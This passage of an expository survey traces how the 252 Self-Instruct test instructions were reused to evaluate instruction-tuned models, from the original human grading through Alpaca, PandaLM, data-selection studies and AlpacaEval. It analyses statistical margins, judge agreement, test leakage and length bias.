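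That is good agreement for open-ended answers, but the mix of models probably raised it. Two raters will easily agree that untuned GPT-3's repetitive text is unacceptable, but they would find it harder to agree about two strong models, where many decisions are between an A and a B rating.

### How the models did

The published results come from one rater, though the other's grades showed the same trends. Wang repeated the results unchanged in the 2025 dissertation. The number of responses with each grade was as follows:

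| Model | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | 0.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0's data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54.4% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 63.9% |
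| InstructGPT-001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 68.7% |
| InstructGPT-002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 82.5% |
| InstructGPT-003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88.1% |

The main result was that GPT-3 trained on the Self-Instruct data came within five percentage points of InstructGPT-001, with 161 acceptable responses against 173. If only responses rated A count, the gap is 16 instructions, or a little over six points. With 252 instructions, the uncertainty on a difference like this is about eight points in either direction if one treats the two models' results as independent, so the test can't establish which model was better. The results are strong evidence that the two were fairly close, and even stronger evidence that the Self-Instruct data prepared GPT-3 for these requests much better than T0's data did.

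The models rank very differently on Super-NaturalInstructions. Adding that collection's training tasks to the Self-Instruct data raised the model's Super-NaturalInstructions score by almost 12 points, but cut its acceptable responses to the 252 instructions from 161 to 137. The research tasks probably taught the model to give short answers in a fixed style, which helps on similar tasks but hurts when a user wants an email or a travel plan. A group that looked only at Super-NaturalInstructions would have chosen the wrong model for a general assistant.

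Because the 252 instructions were new, no model could have seen them beforehand, so the researchers could also include InstructGPT-002 and InstructGPT-003, the later versions missing from the Super-NaturalInstructions comparison.

### More data or better answers

Wang and colleagues also used the test to find out how much generated data GPT-3 needed. They trained it on subsets of different sizes and measured the share of responses that got an A. The share was 31.0% with only the 175 seed tasks and 36.9% with a larger subset, and it almost levelled off after about 16,000 instructions. Training on the full collection, which is more than three times as large, raised it only from 43.7% to 44.4%, a difference of two responses out of 252.

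Improving the answers had a much larger effect. When GPT-3 was trained on outputs that InstructGPT-003 had rewritten, its share of A grades rose from 44.4% to 54.4%, or from 112 responses to 137, compared with 128 for InstructGPT-001. The instructions and inputs were the same, so the errors in GPT-3's original answers must have limited its performance. However, training on a stronger model's answers is distillation, so this result no longer measures how much a model can improve using data it generates itself.

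The 31.0% from the seeds alone is perhaps the most surprising result. Untuned GPT-3 received no A ratings, and training on the 175 hand-written seeds raised the count to 78. Adding the more than 52,000 generated instructions raised it by another 34. Training on 50,000 instances from Super-NaturalInstructions had produced only 74, so a few hours' worth of well-chosen examples did about as well as a much larger collection of research tasks. One explanation is that GPT-3 already had most of the necessary abilities and needed only examples of helpful answers, and another is that the seeds resemble the test instructions.

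### How close the seeds are to the test

The seed tasks and the test instructions are separate sets, and the seed writers did not consult the test. But the researchers wrote the seeds with their labmates, and some of the same researchers wrote the test. Their aims were also similar, since the seed writers were looking for interesting uses of language models and the test writers for applications that users might want.

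Wang and colleagues checked for overlap by comparing each seed instruction with its most similar test instruction. The ROUGE-L score averaged 0.34 for the 252 instructions and 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. Only one seed instruction, "answer the following question", appears word for word in the 252, and the questions that follow it are quite different.

An average of 0.34 is low enough to rule out widespread copying. Two 12-word instructions score about that when they share four words in the same order, and much of that overlap can come from common words like "the" and "given". The difference between 0.34 and 0.21 is harder to interpret because some of it is probably due to length. Task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions often run to several sentences, and a large difference in length limits ROUGE-L. A 12-word seed could score at most 0.39 against a 50-word definition, even if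 the definition contained all its words in order.

Word overlap also misses similarity between tasks, which matters most here. One seed asks for an email to a recruiter turning down a job offer, and one test item asks for a LinkedIn post announcing that the writer has accepted one. The two instructions share only three words in the same order and score about 0.21, but both ask for a short professional message about a job offer, and practice at the first would surely help with the second.

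Models trained on Super-NaturalInstructions did best on that collection's own test tasks, and Wang and colleagues attributed the lead to similar style and formatting. The same reasoning applies to their own test. GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct data with the seeds as examples, so the data probably shares their style. The seeds are closer in style to the 252 instructions than research tasks are. The comparison with T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions therefore favours the Self-Instruct data to some extent. This objection applies less to the comparison with InstructGPT, because OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models on other people's requests and they still did better.

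The paper's footnote for the seed tasks links to the file with the 252 test instructions instead. Anyone who mistook that file for the seed tasks could have trained a model on the test set.

### A test for the models of 2022

Wang and colleagues hoped the set would show how models handle "diverse and unfamiliar instructions". In late 2022, that mostly meant testing whether a model would carry out a request at all. Untuned GPT-3 gave one acceptable response in 252 attempts, and the models between it and the top scorer differed by dozens of acceptable responses. Four broad grades and a few hundred items are enough to detect differences of that size.

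The test instructions are less suitable for finer questions. The researchers imagined what users might want instead of sampling real requests, so a model that gets 64% acceptable here won't necessarily satisfy 64% of users. Each response also gets a single overall grade. If a model writes a good biography for Jane but wrongly uses the third person, the rater has to decide whether the error is minor or significant, and the grade won't show which condition the model missed. The published totals therefore don't show how often a model obeyed limits on length or format.

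The original evaluation was also hard to repeat under the same conditions. An early version of the paper offered the test set on request, and the published version points to a public copy on GitHub with reference answers. Developers of later models could easily have included it in their training data by accident. Other researchers could reuse the instructions, but they didn't have the two graders who had written them and agreed on how to grade the responses, so they had to choose their own way of scoring.

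The test set also left little room for improvement. In the first evaluation, InstructGPT-003 gave acceptable responses to all but 30 of the 252 instructions, so a perfect model would have scored only 12 percentage points higher. If only responses rated A counted, the gap would have been 24 points.

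## The 252 instructions as a shared test, from Alpaca to data-selection research

Within a few months of the Self-Instruct paper, other groups were testing their own models on its 252 instructions. Each group scored the responses differently, so results on the same instructions can vary widely between papers.

### Alpaca and its 179 decided comparisons

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues set out in *Alpaca* to build an instruction-following model that a university could afford to study. They trained LLaMA 7B, a pretrained Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on about 52,000 instructions generated with a simplified version of the Self-Instruct method.

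The Alpaca team used the same 175 seed tasks but replaced untuned GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, which appears as InstructGPT-003 in the original evaluation. They wrote a new prompt with explicit requirements for the tasks and requested 20 instructions at a time, which made generation much cheaper. They also dropped the separate procedure for classification tasks and generated only one instance per instruction. The data cost less than \$500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than \$100.

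Alpaca's teacher model had already given acceptable responses to 88% of the test instructions, so Alpaca was more likely to do well on them.

For the test, five student authors compared Alpaca's responses with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Taori and colleagues concluded that the two models performed very similarly, and were surprised that such a small model could do so well. They did not report ties, but if they compared the models once on each of the 252 instructions, the other 73 comparisons were presumably ties.

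A score of 90 to 89 looks like equality, but 179 comparisons can't establish it. Alpaca's share of the decided comparisons and the 95% margin of error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{90}{179} \approx 0.503, \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} \approx 0.073.$$

The interval runs from about 43% to 58%, so people could prefer text-davinci-003 in as many as 57 of every 100 decided comparisons, or Alpaca in as many as 58. Counting the 73 ties as half a win each would narrow the margin of error to about five points, which is still wide. Reducing it to two points would take about 2,400 decided comparisons, more than 13 times as many. The result makes a very large gap between the models unlikely, at least for these requests and these five judges.

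Alpaca did much worse with a different judge and a larger set of instructions. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA 7B on Alpaca's data and had GPT-4 compare it with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions, including the 252. The model won only 21.4% of the time. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large, so either GPT-4 rates answers differently from the five students or the other 553 instructions suit Alpaca less well. GPT-4 does seem to rate long answers higher. Across the paper's 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a response. But Taori and colleagues say Alpaca's answers are short because text-davinci-003's were, so it isn't clear that length put Alpaca at a disadvantage.

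Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. When they tried Alpaca interactively, they also found a weakness that the 90-to-89 result does not show. The model often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For instance, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which stopped being true in 1974.

### Perplexity, crowdworkers and experts

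Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, in *GPT4All*, avoided judges altogether. They trained LLaMA 7B on 437,605 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, and measured how well it predicted the reference answers to the 252 instructions. Their measure was perplexity. For a request $x$ and a reference answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})\right).$$

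Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every token of the reference a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A single very unexpected token can raise this a lot. If nine tokens have a probability of one half and the tenth has one in a million, the perplexity is 7.4. If the answer is a single token with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is a million. Short reference answers, such as a colour code, can therefore produce enormous values. Anand and colleagues found very large perplexities on a few tasks for every model they tested, and capped the values at 100.

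Their models had much lower perplexities than a version of Alpaca that another user had shared online. They presented the result as a chart and called the evaluation preliminary. Perplexity is easy to compute and needs no judge, but the model never writes a response. It scores well by assigning high probability to the reference answer, even when that answer is poor. For instance, a model that has learned to keep tweets short may well assign low probability to the overlong reference tweet about internships and score worse as a result.

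Peng, Li and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, returned to human judges. They kept Alpaca's instructions, had GPT-4 write new answers, and trained LLaMA 7B on them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then compared this model with Alpaca on the 252 instructions, voting separately on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On helpfulness, the new model got 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca got 19.74%; the rest were ties. On honesty and harmlessness, ties were the most common verdict and Alpaca was slightly ahead, a contrast with helpfulness that a single vote on which response was better would not have shown.

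The workers also compared the new model with GPT-4 and rated the two similarly. Peng and colleagues concluded that training on GPT-4's answers can give "very comparable performance" on new tasks. That greatly overstates how similar the models' abilities are. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained a larger LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, on the same data, it solved 16.5% of a sample of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4. Peng and colleagues also found a gap in a separate test, in which GPT-4 judged answers to 80 other questions. The 252 instructions may include too few tasks on which the models differ, or the workers may have missed the differences. Wang and colleagues had used their co-authors as graders because they worried about the second problem.

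The human evaluation in *How Far Can Camels Go?* used more qualified raters. Its first author, Yizhong Wang, was also first author of the Self-Instruct paper. The researchers combined the 252 instructions with 80 questions from the developers of Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, for a total of 332. They recruited 18 raters, all researchers at the Allen Institute for AI or students at the University of Washington, and encouraged them to look things up. For each pair of responses, a rater decided whether each was acceptable, then chose the more helpful one or declared a tie.

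The main model in the study was Tülu, a LLaMA model trained on a mixture of human-written and model-written data. The 65-billion-parameter version did better than the 7-billion-parameter version but worse than ChatGPT. To measure agreement, the researchers had two raters judge each of 119 examples. The raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. For preferences, an example scored one point when both raters reached the same verdict, half a point when only one declared a tie, and zero when they chose different models. The average was 0.72. Wang, Ivison and colleagues took this noise as a sign that some earlier human evaluations with few examples might be unreliable.

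Acceptability and preference can also rank models differently. One comparison model was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained only on human-written data. On the 805 instructions, GPT-4 preferred its responses to text-davinci-003's 43.4% of the time, compared with 48.6% for the much smaller Tülu. Yet the human raters appeared to find the larger model's responses acceptable more often. A user who mainly wants to avoid bad answers would probably be better off with the larger model.

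HELM Instruct used the 252 instructions as one of seven sources. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 items from every source that had more, so 152 of the 252 went unused. Four models, including GPT-4, responded to the instructions. GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and two groups of crowdworkers then rated each response from 1 to 5 on the five criteria. The seven sources and four sets of ratings produced 28 rankings of the models, and GPT-4 came first in 16 of them. Many of the models scored close to full marks on understandability and lowest on helpfulness and conciseness.

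These scores depend on the rater, though. GPT-4 and Claude usually gave top marks for understandability, while people gave lower scores more often.

### A fixed suite for choosing training data

Researchers soon began to study Alpaca's data itself. Some of its 52,002 examples contain errors or are of little use for training, so a well-chosen subset might produce a better model than the full set. To test this, researchers train one copy of a model on the selected examples and another on all of them, then compare the two copies' responses.

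Li, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) with five sets of instructions, which later work on data selection reused. The sets are the 252 Self-Instruct instructions, Vicuna's 80 questions, 218 instructions from WizardLM (a model trained on Evol-Instruct data), 300 from LIMA (a project that trained a model on a small, carefully chosen dataset), and a set from the chatbot Koala. The published scores imply that the Koala set has 180 items, which would bring the total to 1,030, about a quarter of them from Self-Instruct.

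Li and colleagues selected examples by how little the instruction helps a model predict the answer. They computed the ratio

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the answer, given the instruction}}{\text{loss on the answer alone}},$$

where the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity and IFD stands for instruction-following difficulty. A ratio of 0.3 means that the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict, so the model probably has little left to learn from the example. A ratio of 0.9 suggests a harder example. They discarded examples with a ratio above 1, since an instruction that makes its own answer harder to predict probably doesn't match it.

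To compare two models, GPT-4 gives each response a score from 1 to 10. Model judges can favour a response because of its position, so the researchers submit every pair twice, in opposite orders, and combine the verdicts as follows:

| Verdict in one order | Verdict in the other order | Result for model A |
|---|---|---|
| A better | A better | Win |
| A better | Equal | Win |
| A better | B better | Tie |
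| Equal | Equal | Tie |
| B better | Equal | Loss |
| B better | B better | Loss |

A judge that always preferred the first response would produce only ties under this rule, so pure position bias can't create a winner. The rule doubles the number of judgments, so comparing two models on the full suite takes 2,060.

With $W$ wins and $L$ losses on $N$ instructions, the summary figure is

$$\text{winning score} = \frac{W - L}{N} + 1.$$

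The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the models are level. It is twice the win rate when each tie counts as half a win, so a score of 1.2 corresponds to a win rate of 60%.

A LLaMA 7B model trained on about 5% of Alpaca's data beat the official Alpaca model on this suite. Li and colleagues then had three people compare the two models' responses to 20 instructions from each of the five sets, and the majority decided each comparison. The model trained on less data won 49 times, tied 25 times and lost 26 times. It won 65% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so people seemed to prefer it. In a similar check, a model trained on 10% of WizardLM's data had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

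The preferred model, trained on 5% of Alpaca's data, scored lower than the official Alpaca model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects (36.5 versus 41.7).

### RICo, an example from 2025

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RICo*, used the same five sets, the same rule for wins and the same score. Their method estimates the value of a training example $T$ by placing it in a model's prompt and checking whether the model then gets better at predicting the answer to another task $S$. A longer prompt tends to lower perplexity even if the extra text is meaningless, so they compare the example with random text of the same length:

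$$\text{score}(T \to S) = \frac{\text{PPL}(S \mid \text{random text}) - \text{PPL}(S \mid T)}{\text{PPL}(S) + \epsilon}.$$

PPL is perplexity, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the perplexity of the answer is 10 with nothing added, 9 after random text and 8 after the training example. The score is then about 0.1, because only the drop from 9 to 8 is credited to the example. Yang and colleagues averaged such scores over 1,020 tasks from other datasets. Scoring every example this way would take too long, so they scored a sample, trained a model to recognise high-scoring examples, and used it to sort the rest.

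They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the best 15% of Alpaca's data, about 7,800 examples, and compared it with models trained on data selected by seven other methods. Two of these pick examples by perplexity alone. Alpagasus uses GPT-3.5 to rate the answers, and Deita uses trained models to rate quality and complexity while also considering diversity. Superfilter computes IFD with the small model GPT-2, and Nuggets checks whether an example in the prompt helps with other tasks, but not how much it helps. The net wins below are wins minus losses, calculated from the published scores.

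| RICo compared with | Score on the 252 | Net wins on the 252 | Score on all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.516 | 130 | 1.392 |
| Lowest perplexity | 1.369 | 93 | 1.390 |
| Highest perplexity | 1.845 | 213 | 1.834 |
| Alpagasus | 1.361 | 91 | 1.225 |
| Deita | 1.373 | 94 | 1.321 |
| Superfilter | 1.163 | 41 | 1.079 |
| Nuggets | 1.151 | 38 | 1.127 |

If two models were equally good, a net lead of more than 31 on 252 instructions ($1.96\sqrt{252}$) would rarely occur by chance, and ties would lower that limit. All seven leads exceed 31.

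RICo's lead over Superfilter is less certain than it looks, however. Its net lead across the full suite is 81, 41 of which comes from the Self-Instruct test set. On the other 778 instructions the lead is only 40, and chance could produce a lead of up to about 55 if there were few ties. A different choice of test sets might well have shown no difference between the two methods. These margins for chance account only for the choice of instructions, and retraining the same model with the examples in another order could also shift the results.

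Yang and colleagues also compared their models with ones trained on all of Alpaca's data. For each of three base models, the versions trained on selected data did better on all five test sets. One of these was Llama 2 7B trained on just 1% of the data, or 520 examples. But on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, that model scored only 5.25, compared with 15.48 for the version trained on everything. It was much worse at following explicit constraints, which the five test sets did not reveal. It still beat the full-data version on the 252 instructions, where GPT-4 gave each response one overall score.

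### PandaLM and the testing of judges

The 252 instructions also became a test for model judges. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *PandaLM*, wanted a judge that researchers could run themselves, without paying for an outside service or sending it their data. They trained LLaMA on 300,000 of GPT-3.5's comparisons between responses to Alpaca's instructions, after removing those where GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the order of the responses was switched. PandaLM gives a verdict, explains it and writes its own reference answer. The explanation and reference answer seem to help, because a 7-billion-parameter version trained to give only the verdict agreed with people 47% of the time, compared with 59% for the full version.

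To check the judge against people, they took instructions from the Self-Instruct test set and collected responses from five models of about 7 billion parameters, all trained on Alpaca's data. The ten possible pairs of models gave roughly 2,500 comparisons. Three trained annotators labelled each comparison as a tie or a win for one response. The researchers then removed the comparisons on which the annotators disagreed most, many of which needed specialist knowledge, and kept 999.

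| Judge | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% |
| PandaLM-70B | 66.9% |

Wang, Yu and colleagues reported that the largest PandaLM surpassed GPT-4, but its lead was only four comparisons out of 999. It is fairer to say they did about equally well, which is still a good result for a judge that anyone can run.

Agreement of 66.5% seems low for GPT-4, given that Zheng and colleagues had found more than 80%. Ties account for much of the disagreement. GPT-4 gave 330 ties, while the human labels include only 105. Even if GPT-4 had matched all 105, people would still have had a preference in 225 of the comparisons it called ties. That is at least two-thirds of its 335 disagreements with the human labels. Some of these extra ties probably come from the scoring rule, which turned any verdict that changed with the order of the responses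 into a tie. The same rule in the data-selection suite may also hide differences that people would notice.

The three annotators agreed closely, with an average kappa between 0.85 and 0.88, compared with 0.58 for the two graders who used four grades in the original Self-Instruct evaluation. The three annotators' agreement is high partly because filtering removed about 60% of the comparisons. The remaining ones are easier to judge, and none involves a strong model, so these accuracies may not hold when two good systems are closely matched.

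*CoachLM* (2023), a study of automatic revision of instruction data, used the 252 instructions both as one of its test sets, called Self-Instruct252, and as evidence for its choice of judge, PandaLM-7B. It chose this small model on the grounds that it has 88.3% of GPT-4's ability to evaluate responses. That figure is the ratio of the two models' F1 scores, 0.546 and 0.618, on the PandaLM comparisons, which came from the same 252 instructions. The overlap is a limited advantage, because PandaLM had already been tested on the kind of request it would grade. It may be less reliable on other kinds. On sets of legal and biomedical questions, PandaLM-7B matched GPT-4's verdicts only 47% to 62% of the time.

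### Shared origin and leakage

Many of the models in these studies were trained on Alpaca's data, which was generated from seed tasks written by the same group that wrote the test. Wang and colleagues had checked the seed tasks for overlap with the 252 test instructions, but Taori and colleagues did not report doing so for Alpaca's 52,000 generated instructions.

The effect of the shared origin depends on the comparison. In the RICo experiments, both models learned from Alpaca's data, so any advantage from familiar instructions should largely cancel out. Familiarity may have helped Alpaca against text-davinci-003, which was not trained on Alpaca's data. In the GPT4All comparison, it would have helped the model GPT4All was compared with, since GPT4All's prompts came from other sources. GPT4All still had the lower perplexity, which makes that result a little stronger.

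Wang, Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that familiar instructions are worth little if the answers are poor. They trained LLaMA 13B on several datasets and had GPT-4 compare each version with text-davinci-003 on the 805 instructions:

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct data | GPT-3 | 5.0% |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 13.7% |
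| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca's instructions with new answers | GPT-4 | 63.1% |

The Self-Instruct data is the most closely connected to the test but did worst. The two Alpaca versions use the same instructions, so the 41-point difference between them must come from the answers, including the greater length of GPT-4's. The 252 instructions make up less than a third of the suite, so a small advantage on them might not show in these totals.

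Leakage, where a model trains on the test items, is a separate risk. Wang, Ivison and colleagues could not rule out that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had trained on large parts of their evaluation suite. They thought leakage was less likely to have affected the human and model-judged comparisons than the benchmarks with fixed answers. They had no specific evidence about the 252 instructions.

Leakage would distort a test like GPT4All's the most, because a model that had memorised the reference answers would predict them almost perfectly, and its perplexity would fall close to 1. Memorisation would help less in a comparison judged by GPT-4, where a short or faulty reference answer could easily lose to a fresh response. In data-selection research, both models also start from the same pretrained model, so any leakage during pretraining affects both.

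Researchers can also fit a model to a test without training on its items. Wang, Yu and colleagues used PandaLM to choose better training settings for their five models, trying 80 combinations for each. Human judges then compared the new versions with versions trained with Alpaca's settings, on 170 instructions from the Self-Instruct test set. On average, they preferred the new version 79.8 times and the old one 25.2 times. The paper calls these 170 instructions a validation set, and also describes PandaLM as choosing between candidates on the validation set. If both passages refer to the same instructions, the researchers picked the settings that worked best on the test, and the improvement on other requests is probably smaller.

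## AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval, where the 252 became part of 805

With 252 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about six points. AlpacaFarm, released in May 2023 by a Stanford group that included several of Alpaca's developers, combined the Self-Instruct test set with four others for a total of 805 instructions, which reduces the margin to about three and a half points. The 805 instructions then became the basis of AlpacaEval, an automatic test with a public leaderboard, so a paper that uses AlpacaEval can report results on the 252 without mentioning Self-Instruct.

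### A public substitute for private requests

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted to make it cheap to study methods that train models on human preferences. They used language models in place of the people who normally compare responses, and they needed realistic instructions for testing the results. Their best source was a public demo of Alpaca, where visitors could type whatever they liked. The demo's terms of use did not allow them to publish these requests, so they used the requests as a guide for combining existing public test sets:

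| Source | Instructions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct test set | 252 | 31% |
| Open Assistant, a volunteer chatbot project | 188 | 23% |
| Koala | 156 | 19% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness test set | 129 | 16% |
| Vicuna | 80 | 10% |

Self-Instruct is the largest source, but a model that gains ten points on its 252 instructions and nothing elsewhere gains only about three points overall.

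The eight example instructions in the paper are mostly short. They include "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression", a request for help with handwriting, and a request for a famous speech as a rap song. None specifies how long the response should be. Eight examples can't represent all 805 instructions, but they suggest what the Stanford group considered typical.

### What an r² of 0.97 can establish

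To check whether the 805 instructions were a good substitute for demo requests, Dubois, Li and colleagues picked 200 of those requests by hand, leaving out any that contained personal information or unsafe content or asked about the chatbot itself. They then measured the win rates of 11 systems against text-davinci-003 on both the requests and the instructions. The two groups of win rates had an r² of 0.97, so a straight-line fit between them accounts for 97% of the variation in either one.

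This is strong evidence that the 805 instructions separate weak systems from strong ones much as the demo requests do, but weaker evidence about systems of similar quality, because the 11 systems varied widely in quality. On the 805 instructions, untuned LLaMA 7B won 11% of the time and GPT-4 won 79%, while most of the tuned versions of LLaMA 7B won between 37% and 47%. If the demo requests had ranked six of those tuned versions in the opposite order, with every other system's win rate unchanged, r² would still be about 0.89, by a calculation from the published figures.

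Another comparison in the paper shows the same effect. Rankings from a fully simulated process had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with rankings from a process that used people. The correlation fell to 0.94 when the comparison excluded GPT-4 and other systems the researchers had not trained themselves. That is still high, but the remaining systems were all versions of one 7-billion-parameter model.

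The r² of 0.97 also can't show whether the judge was good, because the same judge scored both sets of instructions. If it favours long answers, it will favour them on both sets, and the win rates will still match. Visitors to the demo were trying out a small research model, so they probably asked for simpler things than people who use an assistant at work. Dubois, Li and colleagues described the 805 instructions as a proxy for "simple demo interactions", and listed the simple, single-turn instructions and the reliance on LLaMA 7B among the limitations of their validation.

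AlpacaFarm separately tested its judge, a pool of 13 simulated annotators made by giving three OpenAI models various prompts. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The simulated verdicts cost \$12 per thousand, while human ones cost \$300.

So the judge was about as good as one more crowdworker, which is a fairly low standard, since guessing would give 50%. The simulated annotators also preferred the longer response about as often as people did (64% of the time versus 62%), and both groups tended to prefer responses that contained lists.

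Crowdworkers preferred a version of LLaMA 7B, tuned by reinforcement learning on human preferences, to text-davinci-003 in 55% of comparisons, but preferred ChatGPT to text-davinci-003 in only 53%. AlpacaFarm says this was probably because ChatGPT had been asked to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, to fit the space available to the simulated annotators. Without that limit, and with a slightly different judge, ChatGPT won 89% of the time and the tuned LLaMA 44%.

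### AlpacaEval 1 and its ceiling

AlpacaEval turned the evaluation half of this work into a tool that anyone could run. According to the documentation on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, it replaced the pool of 13 annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, raised the length limit for responses from 300 tokens to 2,000, and joined each instruction and its input into one text. The last change affected about a quarter of the 805 items. All of those came from Self-Instruct, so roughly 200 of its 252 items must have had a separate input.

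The new judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for an individual crowdworker. The maintainers also tested a rule that always picks the longer response. It agreed with the majority 62.2% of the time, achieving more than three-quarters of a crowdworker's advantage over guessing. Agreement with these crowdworkers is therefore poor evidence that a judge can recognise a good answer. The maintainers suspected that the preference for longer responses came partly from how they had collected the human judgments, and noted that their crowdworkers often put style ahead of factual accuracy.

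The first version of AlpacaEval compared every model with text-davinci-003. GPT-4 won 95.3% of the time, Claude 88.4% and ChatGPT 86.1%. Stronger models soon had almost no room to score higher, since a model that wins 95 comparisons out of 100 can show an improvement in only the other five. *Self-Judge* (2024) reports AlpacaEval scores of 97.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 95.0% for Tülu 2 DPO 70B, an open model.

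AlpacaEval 2 came out in January 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo as both the comparison model and the judge. It also replaced the judge's plain verdicts with probabilities. The software reads the probability the judge assigns to each choice and averages these over the instructions. If the judge gives a model's response a 60% chance of being the better one, the model gets 0.6 of a win.

The scores changed substantially even though the instructions stayed the same. The last column of the table below gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for response length and was added in March 2024.

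| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% | 38.1% |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 23.6% | 2.1% | 4.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% in the second version because it is being compared with itself. Its lead over GPT-4 grew from about 2 points to 26, while Alpaca's lead over Falcon shrank from about 3 points to half a point. A stronger opponent makes it easier to distinguish strong models but harder to distinguish weak ones. It doesn't make the instructions harder. If two models answer a simple question equally well, the judge still has to pick one, and its choice may depend on style.

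### Length bias and the length-controlled win rate

Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carries a warning that its judges may favour models with longer outputs. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily a developer could exploit this. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, and these answers won 64.3% of the time against its ordinary ones. When they asked it to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, it won only 22.9% of the time. Changing one sentence of the prompt therefore moved the same model's score by 41 points.

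Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if the two models' responses had been equally long. It begins with a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a probability from several factors. For a model $m$, a comparison model $b$ and an instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers $m$ is

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

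The term $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between the models. In the length term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in their lengths, and $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1, so a response that is already far longer than the other gains little from extra length. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

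After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and average over the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big).$$

Suppose a model is somewhat worse than the comparison model, with $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.5$, but its response is one standard deviation longer. If $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1 and we ignore the difficulty term, the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, so the predicted win rate is $\sigma(0.26)$, or about 56%. Without the length term, it is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 38%, so the model appeared to win only because its response was longer.

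The difficulty values come from a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard and then stay fixed. The other terms come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.

The correction reduces the effect of prompting for longer or shorter answers:

| Model | Type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
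| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Ordinary | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Ordinary | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

The length correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to about 10, but the gap between concise and detailed answers is still 12 points for the two other models. Part of that gap may be fair, because a concise answer can leave out something useful, and a regression on length can't separate useful detail from padding.

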